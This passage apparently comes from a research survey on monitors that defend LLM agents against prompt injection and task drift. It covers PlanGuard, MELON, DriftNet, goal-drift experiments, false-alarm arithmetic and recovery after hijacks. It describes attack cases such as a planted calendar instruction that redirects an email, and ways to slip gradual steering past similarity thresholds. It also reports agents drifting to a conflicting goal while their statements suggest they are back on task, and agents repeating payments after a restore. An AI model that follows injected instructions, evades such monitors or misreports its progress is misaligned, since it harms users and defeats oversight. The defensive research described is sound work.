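1. Before the agent starts, a separate planning model reads the user's instruction and the descriptions of the available tools. It lists the calls it expects the task to need, with their arguments.
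2. The agent works as usual, and PlanGuard intercepts each call it proposes.
3. If the call exactly matches one on the list, it goes ahead. If its tool is not on the list, PlanGuard blocks it.
4. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another language model reads the user's instruction, the list, the proposed call and the agent's stated reason for it. This verifier decides whether the difference is harmless.

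PlanGuard uses the verifier because two models rarely write arguments identically. One may write "last_week" and the other "lastweek". Adding the verifier cut the share of harmless actions that PlanGuard wrongly blocked from 27% to 1.0% in one part of the test and from 38% to 3.3% in the other.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. They told the agent to execute any command it found in a tool result, so that the model's own caution would not hide the defence's effect. PlanGuard cut attack success from 72.8% to zero, but that instruction made the starting figure higher than it would be for an ordinary agent. The false-positive rates do not show how many complete tasks the agent would finish.

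The researchers are right that planted text cannot influence the list of expected actions, since the planner never reads that text. The agent's actions can still depart from the user's intent, though the researchers conclude otherwise, because the verifier can make mistakes and it reads arguments and reasons written by an agent that has read the planted text. InjecAgent tests this weakness only lightly, because most of its attacks call for tools that the user's task does not need, and the list alone would block those.

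PlanGuard should use less compute than MELON or AttriGuard, since it needs one planning call per request and a verifier call only when the arguments differ. But its planner has to identify in advance every tool the task will require.

### The right tool and the wrong recipient

Jia and colleagues give an example in which a user asks the agent to email Alice to confirm a meeting, and the agent prepares an email to Bob. This could happen if the agent first looked up the meeting in a shared calendar where an outsider had planted an instruction to write to Bob. A monitor that checks only the tool's name would miss the change of recipient, because the user did ask the agent to send an email.

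| Monitor | What it compares | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | The user's task needs the email tool | Allow |
| Task Shield | Bob does not match the recipient in the request, so the call should score 0 | Block |
| MELON | With the request hidden, the model also writes to Bob | Block |
| AttriGuard | The shadow run writes to Alice, and the request names her | Block |
| PlanGuard | The list contains an email to Alice, and the verifier finds no reason for the change | Block |

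These are the decisions the designs should produce, but each depends on a model behaving as intended. For instance, if the rewritten calendar entry still led AttriGuard's shadow run to email Bob, the two calls would match and the email would go out.

Experiments with a list of permitted tools show why a tool call's arguments also need checking. In Jia and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, such a list reduced attack success to 4.2% in AgentDojo's office suite but only to 11.1% in its banking suite, where many user tasks already need the tool that sends money. Task Shield, which also checks arguments, reduced attack success to 0.4% and 6.3%, respectively, though its rate was still highest in the banking suite.

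A monitor also needs a rule for which arguments to compare. For an email, MELON compares only the recipients and ignores the subject and body, because the wording of the same message will differ between the two runs. For a payment it compares the recipient and the amount, and for most other tools it compares everything. Even then, Zhu and colleagues warn that a low similarity threshold could confuse a payment to a friend with one to an attacker, because the two descriptions may look similar. Changing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made little difference in their tests, though.

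Free text is harder to check than a recipient. If the email still goes to Alice but the planted text has changed what it says, MELON can't detect the change from the call. PlanGuard will almost never find an exact match for the body of a message, so its verifier has to judge nearly every email. AttriGuard's comparison is designed to tolerate changes in wording, so it could miss a small one that alters the time of a meeting.

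### When the right action depends on outside text

The monitors can check Alice's name because the user supplied it. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The file lists a car rental for 98.70 and includes a request to transfer that amount to a certain account. The file contains no injection, but the agent cannot know the amount or the account until it reads the file.

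MELON blocks the payment. In the masked run, the model reads the bill's request for a transfer and proposes sending the same amount to the same account. Because the calls match, MELON classifies the action as caused by the data. That is correct, but the user wanted the payment details to come from the bill.

MELON wrongly stopped 9.3% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks with GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues write that in all nine cases the user asked the agent to follow unverified instructions from outside (though their appendix counts only eight). They argue that these alarms reveal real security risks and shouldn't count as errors. That is fair when a user tells an agent to do everything on a web page's to-do list. It is less convincing when a user just wants to pay a bill and would reasonably call the alarm a mistake.

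When the task is to pay a bill, PlanGuard's planner can predict that the agent will need to read a file and make a transfer, but it can't predict the account number. The verifier therefore has to decide without seeing the bill, and can only judge whether the payment seems reasonable. When the task is to carry out a to-do list, even the tools are unknown in advance, and PlanGuard would block any that the planner had not predicted.

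Task Shield should allow the payment because paying the bill contributes directly to the user's goal. AttriGuard probably would too, because the rewritten bill still contains the amount and the account, and the user's request gives the agent a reason to pay. But if an outsider had replaced the account number, both monitors would probably still allow the payment, since the request doesn't specify the correct account.

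All four methods therefore tend to treat the genuine bill and the altered one alike. To tell them apart, a monitor would need information from another source, such as a list of the user's known payees.

Outside text causes less trouble when it only selects from options the user has given. He and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it is not. An ordinary page would give MELON's masked run no instruction to send an email, and PlanGuard's planner could put both emails on its list. An email to Carol would match neither option, so a monitor could recognise that it departs from the task without knowing the page's language.

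## Tracking drift over a whole conversation

A conversation can drift from its task so gradually that a check on single actions passes every step, so some monitors track the whole conversation. The simplest compare the subject of each message with the task anchor, the trusted record of what the user asked for. More elaborate ones check the full sequence of steps for the point where the agent went wrong.

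### Measuring distance from the anchor

An embedding model, like the one MELON uses to compare tool calls, turns texts about similar things into lists of numbers, or vectors, that point in similar directions. If *a* is the vector of the anchor and *m*ₜ is the vector of the message at turn *t*, their cosine similarity is:

*s*ₜ = ( *a* · *m*ₜ ) / ( ‖*a*‖ ‖*m*ₜ‖ )

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. The monitor flags any message whose similarity falls below a limit.

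This rule ignores everything that came before the message. To notice slower changes, the monitor can also keep a running average of the distance from the anchor:

*d*ₜ = 0.7 *d*ₜ₋₁ + 0.3 (1 − *s*ₜ)

In this example with invented numbers, the smoothed distance starts at *d*₀ = 0.20, and the monitor raises an alarm if a single similarity falls below 0.40 or the smoothed distance rises above 0.35.

| Turn | Similarity to the anchor | Smoothed distance | Alarm |
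|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.19 | No |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.20 | No |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.28 | No |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.34 | No |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.40 | Yes |

No message falls below the limit of 0.40, but by the fifth turn the smoothed distance has crossed the alarm level.

If the similarity stayed constant at *s*, the smoothed distance would settle at 1 − *s*. With an alarm level of 0.35, a conversation therefore can't stay below a similarity of 0.65 for long without triggering an alarm. A harmless conversation that settled at 0.60 would trigger it after four turns, while an attacker who kept every message above 0.65 would never trigger it. The right levels also depend on the embedding model, so an operator would have to set them using labelled conversations.

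### An on-topic order to buy shares

Suppose the user has asked the financial assistant for news about the AI market, and at turn three the research agent orders it to buy shares in a company they are discussing. The order mentions the company and the market, so its similarity to the anchor might be 0.80. The order would then pass the check on single messages, and the smoothed distance would stay at 0.20. If the order came right after turn five, it would lower the smoothed distance from 0.40 to 0.34, below the alarm level.

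Similarity measures what a text is about, not whether the sender has the authority to order a purchase. The order is about the AI market. A news report that investors are buying the shares, a warning against buying them and an order to buy them could all score similarly. An operator who used only cosine similarity for Unit 42's anchor check could therefore miss the share purchase in Unit 42's demonstration.

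### Classifiers that read the system prompt

Cosine similarity also misses many off-topic messages. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, compared it with classifiers trained to decide whether a user's message falls within the scope of a system prompt. They wanted a detector that developers could have ready before launch, when no real user messages exist, so they had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of them off-topic. They tested the detectors on 17,201 pairs.

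They trained two kinds of small model. A bi-encoder turns the system prompt and the message into separate vectors and compares them. A cross-encoder processes both as one text, so it can relate individual words in the message to individual words in the prompt.

| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 97% | 42% |
| Comparison with six labelled examples | 0.90 | 94% | 63% |
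| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 99% | 95% |
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini, without training | 0.99 | 95% | 99% |

At the chosen threshold, cosine similarity was nearly always right when it flagged a message, but it missed 58% of the off-topic ones. A different threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. The trained classifiers made few errors of either kind, and did about as well on test sets written by three other language models. But all of these messages were synthetic, and real users may write differently.

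The classifiers did less well on JailbreakBench, an outside collection of harmless and hostile prompts. The bi-encoder's AUROC fell to 0.92, and the cross-encoder's fell to 0.80, although it had done best on synthetic data. But this is an odd test of topic detection, because Chua and colleagues paired each prompt with a random system prompt, which presumably made many of the harmless prompts off-topic too.

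The classifiers need little compute, taking about 30 milliseconds per message on an older graphics card. They work best when the system prompt describes a narrow job, because almost nothing is off-topic for an assistant that may chat about anything. They also read each message without the surrounding conversation, so a reply such as "yes, the second one" could belong to any subject.

### Rules for a dialogue

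NVIDIA's topic-following work takes the earlier conversation into account. In *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024), the system prompt states in plain language which subjects a chatbot may discuss, which it must avoid, how the conversation should proceed and what tone to use. For example, an assistant that books eye exams may talk about vision care but must not give a medical opinion.

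The researchers had language models write 1,080 dialogues in nine fields, from banking to computer troubleshooting. For each dialogue, a model also wrote five "distractors", messages in which the user tries to change the subject. They then trained a chatbot with 43 billion parameters to decline the distractors and answer everything else. They kept the banking dialogues for testing, and two experts wrote harder distractors for 20 of them.

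| Chatbot | Synthetic distractors declined | Human-written distractors declined | On-topic messages wrongly declined in the human-written test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74.0% | 52.5% | 0.3% |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 47.3% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Trained on dialogues by GPT-4-Turbo | 99.2% | 74.7% | 0.5% |
| Trained on dialogues by Mixtral | 99.8% | 94.9% | 3.3% |

Training helped a great deal, but the synthetic test made three of the four chatbots look much better than they were. (The scoring program recognised a refusal by stock phrases such as "I am sorry", so it may have missed some polite refusals by the untrained models.)

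About two-thirds of the synthetic distractors broke the rule on permitted subjects, compared with a third of those written by human experts. The experts' distractors more often broke rules about tone, the order of the conversation or forbidden subjects, and had a higher cosine similarity to the message before them. Sreedhar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that has just booked a flight to Miami. A request for a good book is an obvious change of subject, but a question about the best beaches near Miami follows naturally from the booking, though it is equally outside the chatbot's job. A monitor based on similarity would be most likely to miss this kind of change.

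NVIDIA also offers a separate classifier that takes the system prompt and the conversation up to the user's latest message, then labels that message as on-topic or off-topic, according to its *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control* page. NVIDIA's tutorial *Restrict Topics with Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM* uses the classifier to screen the message before it reaches the main model.

All these tools check what a user asks. In Unit 42's demonstrations, the user's request was on-topic and the harmful messages came from another agent. An operator could run a classifier on the other agent's messages instead, but it would need a rule about who may order trades, because a rule that only limits the conversation to shares would let a trade order through.

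### Drift without an attacker

An agent can also drift from its task when nobody has tried to hijack it. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated hedge fund. The system prompt gives the agent a goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news reports put pressure on it to pursue a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions. This pressure is similar to what a real fund's stakeholders might apply, and it doesn't depend on a hidden instruction.

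Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured drift by what the agent owns:

*GD*ₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 ( *B*_goal − *B*_other ) / *B*_total

*B*_goal is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, *B*_other is the money in shares that serve the other goal, and *B*_total is the whole budget. An agent with 80% of its budget in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2. If it later sells the wrong shares and buys the right ones, its drift returns to zero.

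GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps under pressure, but the newer models showed almost no drift. Each newer model then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction, although both had kept to the goal when they started from the beginning. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in their reasoning modes, usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it.

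This gap between stating a goal and pursuing it was clearer in a longer test, where the agent had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran those 32 steps and ten more before another model took over, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within the next ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable shares but kept the old environmental ones, even though the system prompt told them to use the whole budget. A monitor would have had to check the portfolio to detect this, because the agents' statements alone could have suggested that they were back on task.

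Arike and colleagues had already found evidence that agents tend to continue patterns in their context. When they replaced the first phase of a run with one long message repeating a single token, the agent drifted relatively little, so the length of the text alone does not explain drift. The agent drifted more when they kept the user's messages but replaced its replies with repeated random sentences. Inherited drift is consistent with this tendency to continue patterns, since the new agent starts with a long record of decisions that served the wrong goal.

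Training a model to respect the instruction hierarchy may not prevent drift. Menon and colleagues gave models a system prompt and a user message with opposite goals. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 family models, yet it was among the most prone to inherit drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always followed the user, but resisted drift better than Qwen in several other tests.

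The size of the effect depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The assigned goal there was to put insured patients first, and drift meant putting the sickest first, so a high drift score does not always mean the agent behaved worse. The researchers ran each emergency-room experiment only five times and each trading experiment ten times. Both settings offered a simple choice between two goals, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

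Menon and colleagues advise operators to watch the context that one agent passes to another. A monitor has to compare the agent's behaviour with the original task. If it treated the recent conversation as normal, it would share the models' weakness, because after 30 steps of bad trades, another looks ordinary.

### Labels for every step

To train a monitor that reads whole runs, researchers need examples that show where each run went wrong. In September, *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) released such a collection, with 12,536 runs and 71,024 steps across email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. Each step has one of four labels: benign (B), injection point (I), hijacked (H) or failed injection (F). A step is an injection point if its tool result contains an instruction that the agent later follows, and a failed injection if the agent refuses to follow it.

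| Type of run | Order of the labels | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | B throughout | 4,000 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | B throughout | 1,500 |
| Full hijack | B, then I, then H to the end | 3,136 |
| Partial hijack | B, then I, then one or two H, then B again | 1,500 |
| Delayed execution | B, then I, then B, then one H, then B again | 900 |
| Failed attack | B, then F, then B again | 1,500 |

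In one full hijack, a user applies for a loan and asks about the fees. The fee lookup result contains a planted instruction, and the agent responds by adding an outsider to the account as a beneficiary. In a harmless run that looks suspicious, an email asks for a document to be sent to an audit address, but the address belongs to the user's own company. Each run includes a list of the user's contacts so that a detector can tell harmful runs from harmless ones.

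Llama 3.3 70B wrote each run in a single response, including the tool results and the labels, following instructions for that type of run, so none of the runs came from working agents. A program checked the structure, and a manual check of 1,200 runs found 99.6% correctly labelled. When the researchers had the same Llama model review the collection, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 suspicious-looking harmless runs, often on the grounds that they should be labelled as attacks. A general model asked to check a conversation may therefore react to how alarming the content looks and ignore what the agent did.

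### DriftNet

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, also from September, used these labels to train a small detector. It works on the log of a run:

1. For each step, an existing language model turns the tool's name, the agent's reasoning, the arguments and the result into a list of 768 numbers.
2. Software adds four numbers that record whether the agent's action involves email addresses or web addresses outside the user's known contacts and their organisations.
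3. A small neural network with fewer than two million parameters reads all the steps together, so its view of each step can depend on what came before and after.
4. One part of the network estimates the probability that an injection has hijacked the run. Another gives every step one of the four labels.

The researchers compared DriftNet with a simple statistical model that used six surface features, such as the number of outside recipients and suspicious keywords. They trained and tested both models on the same runs.

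| Type of run | Flagged by the surface model | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed execution | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Failed attack | 17.0% | 0% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Harmless | 9.0% | 1.5% |

DriftNet had an F1 score of 0.983 and identified the exact injection point in 98.7% of the attacked runs. It averaged 0.979 on a measure of how well it found the hijacked steps, which is the number of steps in both the true and the predicted set divided by the number in either. If steps 4 to 6 were hijacked and the detector marked steps 5 to 7, the score would be 2/4, or 0.5. An operator could use the injection point and the marked steps to decide which actions to undo and which source to distrust.

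### What DriftNet may have memorised

A detector can do well on synthetic runs by learning patterns typical of the model that generated them. AgentDrift contains only 250 task templates, so Pinjari and Saint-Germain made sure no template appeared in both the training and test runs. They compared 20 versions of DriftNet on a separate validation set, where F1 ranged only from 0.983 to 0.993, and ran the chosen version on the test set once. These precautions make it unlikely that DriftNet just recognised the tasks or that the result came from a lucky choice of version.

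DriftNet could still rely on other shortcuts. A single invented web domain appears in 28.9% of the injected texts. In every field except email, most of the invented users and companies appear in only one type of run, because the jobs that generated the runs did not share one pool of names. A lookup using only each run's invented setting could tell attacked runs from others 86.9% of the time, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the more common answer. DriftNet's four added numbers do not identify anyone, but the text it reads includes the names.

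Names could help explain how well DriftNet labels individual steps, although Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that they can't. If the names reveal the type of run, they also largely reveal where the injection is. It comes at step 2 in all delayed executions and nearly all partial hijacks, and at step 3 in 91% of full hijacks. Someone who knew only the type of each attacked run could guess the injection point correctly about 95% of the time.

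The email runs are better evidence for DriftNet because the same names appear in every type of run, so the lookup fails. DriftNet's F1 there was 0.990, slightly above its overall score, so it evidently does not need the names to recognise attacks. It could still rely on other patterns in the generator's output. The researchers recommend replacing names with placeholders or ensuring that no invented setting appears in both the training and test data, but they have not yet tested DriftNet with either change.

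The agents in AgentDrift are also unusually explicit about attacks. For failed attacks, Llama had to make the agent explain its refusal in two or three sentences, and for partial hijacks, the agent had to name what was wrong when it returned to its task. DriftNet's input includes this reasoning, which probably makes both types easier to recognise. A real agent might resume its task without comment, and its log might not include its reasoning. Delayed executions did not require such an explanation, and DriftNet missed more of them than of any other type.

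Its 26 errors on the 1,722 test runs would be hard to fix by moving the threshold, because it gave 11 of the 12 missed attacks a probability below 0.12 and 12 of the 14 false alarms one above 0.99. Some of these errors probably come from faulty data, since in nine of the missed attacks the supposed injection point contained no readable instruction.

DriftNet reads completed logs, so it would have reported the purchase of the ten shares only after the trade. It could instead score a run after every step, without using the later steps, but the researchers have not tested this.

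### Gradual steering

Another agent can steer a conversation over many turns, as the research agent did with its questions in Unit 42's first demonstration. That exchange filled 17 rows of the activity log, compared with four for the share purchase. Unit 42 considers such an agent more dangerous than a planted document because the agent can build trust and adapt each message to the last reply. Unit 42 also cites research showing that attacks by humans over several turns are harder to defend against than single-message attacks.

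Agents seem to become easier to divert from their task as conversations get longer. Nearly all the chatbots that Sreedhar and colleagues tested engaged with more distractors as the dialogues grew longer. In the trading simulation, most models drifted more after a 32-step first phase than after a 16-step one.

A monitor that compared each message only with the previous one would be easy to evade through gradual changes. Suppose each message's vector is 15 degrees from the last, always in the same direction. Neighbouring messages would have a similarity of 0.97, but after six messages the conversation would be at a right angle to the anchor, with a similarity of zero. Comparing every message with the original anchor avoids this, as long as only the user can change the anchor.

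The anchor is less useful when the questions steering the conversation stay on topic, as the research agent's did. Each question might pass the check on its own, even though the answers together reveal far more than a request for news requires. A monitor could keep a running record of everything the assistant has disclosed and compare it with what the task needs. Unit 42 did not test such a record, and its check for unrelated topics is not a substitute.

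AgentDrift can't show how well a detector would handle gradual steering. Its runs have only 3 to 11 steps, involve one agent and contain at most one injection, nearly always near the start. Pinjari and Saint-Germain say they have not tested DriftNet on longer runs, where drift may develop slowly, or against attackers who know about the detector. Their labels would also be hard to apply to a conversation like Unit 42's first demonstration, because an attack spread over many harmless-looking questions may have no single step where the injection begins.

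## False alarms and what to do when a monitor fires

When a monitor raises an alarm, the agent's software has to respond, for example by removing the suspicious text, starting again, asking the user or stopping. The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be genuine. If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even when the monitor is quite accurate.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

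Suppose a company's agents receive 100,000 tool results, ten of which contain an injection. A scanner catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results. It raises about 9.5 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If π is the share of results that contain an injection, *T* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is:

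precision = π*T* / ( π*T* + (1 − π)*F* )

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

A higher detection rate hardly reduces the share of alarms that are false. If the scanner caught all ten injections but still flagged 1% of harmless results, 99% of its alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the attack rate.

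An operator could require two scanners to agree. If each had a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be 0.01%, and the pair would still catch about 90% of injections. In practice, the same odd text will probably trigger false alarms in both.

Confirming such a low false-alarm rate also takes a large test. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a scanner called Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 harmless tool results from AgentDojo. Even if those were a random sample of an agent's work, having no false alarms would only rule out rates above about 0.9% with 95% confidence. To rule out rates above 0.01%, the scanner would need to process about 30,000 harmless results with no false alarms.

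Published tests can hide the false-alarm problem because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' logs. In test sets with both harmless and bad runs, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases.

The researchers then calculated what share of alarms from AlignmentCheck, which compares an agent's actions with the user's request, would be real if attackers had hijacked 2% of runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the auditor, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17.3% of harmless ones, so about one alarm in ten would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 3.8% of harmless runs, and about one alarm in three would be real. The AUROC was almost the same for both, at 0.930 and 0.934, so an operator could not have seen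 this difference from AUROC alone.

The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless work the agent is doing. On AgentDrift, which includes harmless runs that look suspicious, the Claude version flagged 31.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, only about one alarm in twenty would be real.

### Many checks in one session

A long session gives a scanner many chances to make a mistake. If it runs 40 checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the share of harmless sessions with at least one false alarm is:

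1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the share would be 0.4%.

Treating false alarms as independent is only an approximation, because results in the same session often share a source, format or subject. Liu tested detectors by running the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks without a model or an attack, so every result was harmless. The tasks averaged 3.5 results each. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the results, including a plain message that a password had been updated. If its errors were independent and every task had the average number of results, it would have stopped about 70% of the tasks, but it stopped 59.8%. The same calculation gives 74% for the first Prompt Guard, which stopped 53.6%. Differences in the number of results per task explain part of the gap, and clustering of alarms in the same tasks probably explains much of the rest. Clustered alarms disturb fewer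 sessions, but a user whose ordinary work looks suspicious may have to deal with them repeatedly.

Operators also need to measure false alarms on their own agent's tool results. The scanner ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages in Liu's test, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results and 66.9% of those from a simulated customer-service agent. A threshold may not carry over to new kinds of work either. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt DriftNet's design and trained it on AgentDrift. The rebuilt detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless runs in fields it was trained on, but 4.6% to 10.6% in three fields left out of its training.

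### Alarms on legitimate work

Snowflake, a cloud data company, reviewed 610 internal agent sessions that its detector had flagged. Reviewers confirmed 21 of the detections, or 3.4%. They classed 561 sessions as authorised engineering or security work, two as possible detections and 26 as needing more context. Even if all 28 uncertain cases were genuine, the share of correct alarms would rise only to 8%.

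The detector looks for users who direct an agent to misuse computer systems, so the review illustrates the problem of false alarms but does not measure accuracy at detecting injections. Most of the flagged work involved the same operations as an attack, such as checking permissions or reviewing a system's defences. The model's confidence did little to distinguish real alarms from false ones, and reviewers had to examine the original request and whether anyone had authorised the work. Snowflake warns that the figures do not represent accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the review criteria were conservative.

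Text scanners make similar mistakes. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) examined a detector's false alarms on NotInject, the test set of harmless sentences with trigger words. The largest groups of false alarms were technical instructions and discussions of security.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing how defences treat useful instructions. Every task depends on at least one such instruction, for example a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The benchmark has 60 user tasks, involving shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 attack cases. The table shows results for GPT-4o with three scanners.

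| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

ProtectAI and PIGuard had low attack success rates, but they rejected helpful instructions along with hostile ones, so the agent could do almost nothing. PromptGuard 2 let the agent work normally when there was no attack. Under attack, the agent's utility fell because PromptGuard 2 discards the whole tool result when it finds an injection, including information the agent needs. This loss comes from how the software responds to a correct alarm, so better detection alone would not fix it.

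Defences that plan in advance also did badly. A filter that chose the permitted tools at the start reduced utility to 8.3%, and CaMeL completed no tasks. CaMeL's result may partly reflect its setup, since *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. Meta-SecAlign did much better, with 55.0% utility and 9.0% attack success. It was trained to ignore outside instructions, but it evidently still used many of the helpful ones.

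Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask for confirmation, because the agents often stopped to ask and left tasks unfinished. The benchmark therefore does not show how the defences would perform if an agent could consult its user.

### What each response protects and costs

| Response | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Add a warning and continue | All the information in the tool result | The agent may still follow the injection |
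| Remove the passage and continue | The rest of the result and the work done so far | The agent may lose a helpful instruction or a fact it needs |
| Retry from a clean state | Later decisions, because the injected text is no longer in the agent's context | The agent repeats work, may read the same text again, and may repeat completed actions |
| Ask the user in the conversation | The user's control over an ambiguous request | The user has to stop and decide, and a hijacked agent may word the question misleadingly |
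| Require confirmation through a separate channel | Money, data or accounts that the next action would affect | The action has to wait, and the user may approve it out of habit |
| End the session | Anything the agent has not yet disclosed or changed | The user loses unfinished work, and completed actions remain |

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses the mildest of these responses in its automatic mode, according to the unofficial guide Claude Almanac. When a scanner finds hostile content in a tool result, the software adds a warning to the agent's context and lets the agent continue. This avoids the losses that PromptGuard 2 caused in AgentDyn, but it relies on the agent to heed the warning, and in several experiments models followed injections they had recognised.

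The choice also depends on what the agent is about to do. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that stopping would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping honest work. Stopping is worthwhile if:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

With 9.5 true alarms for every 1,000 false ones, *H* must be more than about 105 times *C*. A short delay before a large payment could easily meet this condition, but abandoning an hour of research because of one suspicious sentence probably would not. An operator could let the agent keep reading after a weak alarm but hold any payment, deletion or outgoing message until someone has checked it.

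Unit 42 proposes ending the session after a significant departure from the task. This makes sense when the remote agent is malicious, because it could otherwise keep adapting its messages. But some of AgentDojo's attacks aim only to stop the agent from completing the user's task. If every alarm ended the session, these attacks would succeed whenever the monitor detected them.

### Why clearing the conversation does not undo an action

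If an agent emails an outsider before the monitor fires, deleting the record from the conversation changes what the agent reads next but leaves the email in the recipient's inbox. It is possible to send a follow-up asking the recipient to ignore the email or, if the agent bought ten unwanted shares, to sell them at the current price. Neither action restores the earlier situation, and a recipient can't be made to forget what the agent disclosed.

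Clearing the conversation can make matters worse, because the agent may lose its record of what it has done. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that made a payment to a simulated bank and then returned to a saved state from before the payment. It paid again in all ten trials, but in none of the ten trials where it did not return to a saved state. Banks can normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the agent generated a new number each time. The researchers also surveyed reported problems in 12 agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents, and found that none guaranteed that an action would happen only once.

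An approval can also reappear when the agent returns to a saved state. In two trials, the agent reused a single-use approval with a server that kept no record of used approvals. When the server kept a record, it rejected every attempt at reuse.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the call matched a completed action, the software would return the earlier result instead of repeating the action. If the call differed in an important detail, such as the recipient, the software would block it. They have not built this system, and the second model could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes an existing system, Crab, that also returns saved responses to keep a restored agent from repeating completed actions.

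### Finding a safe point to return to

A recovery method from August 2026 decides whether it is safe to go back at all. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, distinguish three cases:

- **Transient read drift:** the agent only read data, and the cause was a one-off error. Returning to an earlier point should be enough.
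- **Persistent read drift:** the agent only read data, but the cause is still there, such as a hostile email in the inbox. The agent has to go back and also receive a warning about the cause.
- **Write drift:** the agent changed something outside the conversation. Going back cannot undo the change, so a person has to take over.

A small language model, separate from the agent, works through the log:

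1. An outside detector supplies the step where the drift seems to have started. (DriftNet's step labels could serve this purpose.)
2. The small model judges whether that step serves the user's task.
3. If the step does not, the model lists any changes the agent made. It then uses the documentation of the affected applications to judge which changes are reversible.
4. The software moves back one step and repeats the check until it finds several steps in a row that serve the task.
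5. If the drifting agent only read data, the software restores the conversation to a point before the drift. If the agent changed anything, the software sends a report to a person.

The published algorithm starts at the suspected beginning of the drift and checks only earlier steps, so it would miss an email the agent sent after that point. Starting from the latest step would avoid this.

The researchers tested recovery from read drift on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday applications. They caused the drift by inserting an instruction for a different task. The table shows the average task-completion score when the recovery model was either Granite 3.3 2B, which they had trained for recovery, or the large model that also ran the agent.

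| Type of drift and agent | No drift | Drift without recovery | Recovery with Granite | Recovery with the agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient, GPT-4o | 35.3% | 0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Persistent, GPT-4o | 42.5% | 0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| Persistent, GPT-4o-mini | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

Granite restored most of GPT-4o's lost performance, but without the special training it restored none in the transient test. GPT-4o-mini recovered much less completely from persistent drift and often failed to use the warning. The small differences in the table mean little, because GPT-4o's score without drift was 35.3% in one test and 42.5% in the other.

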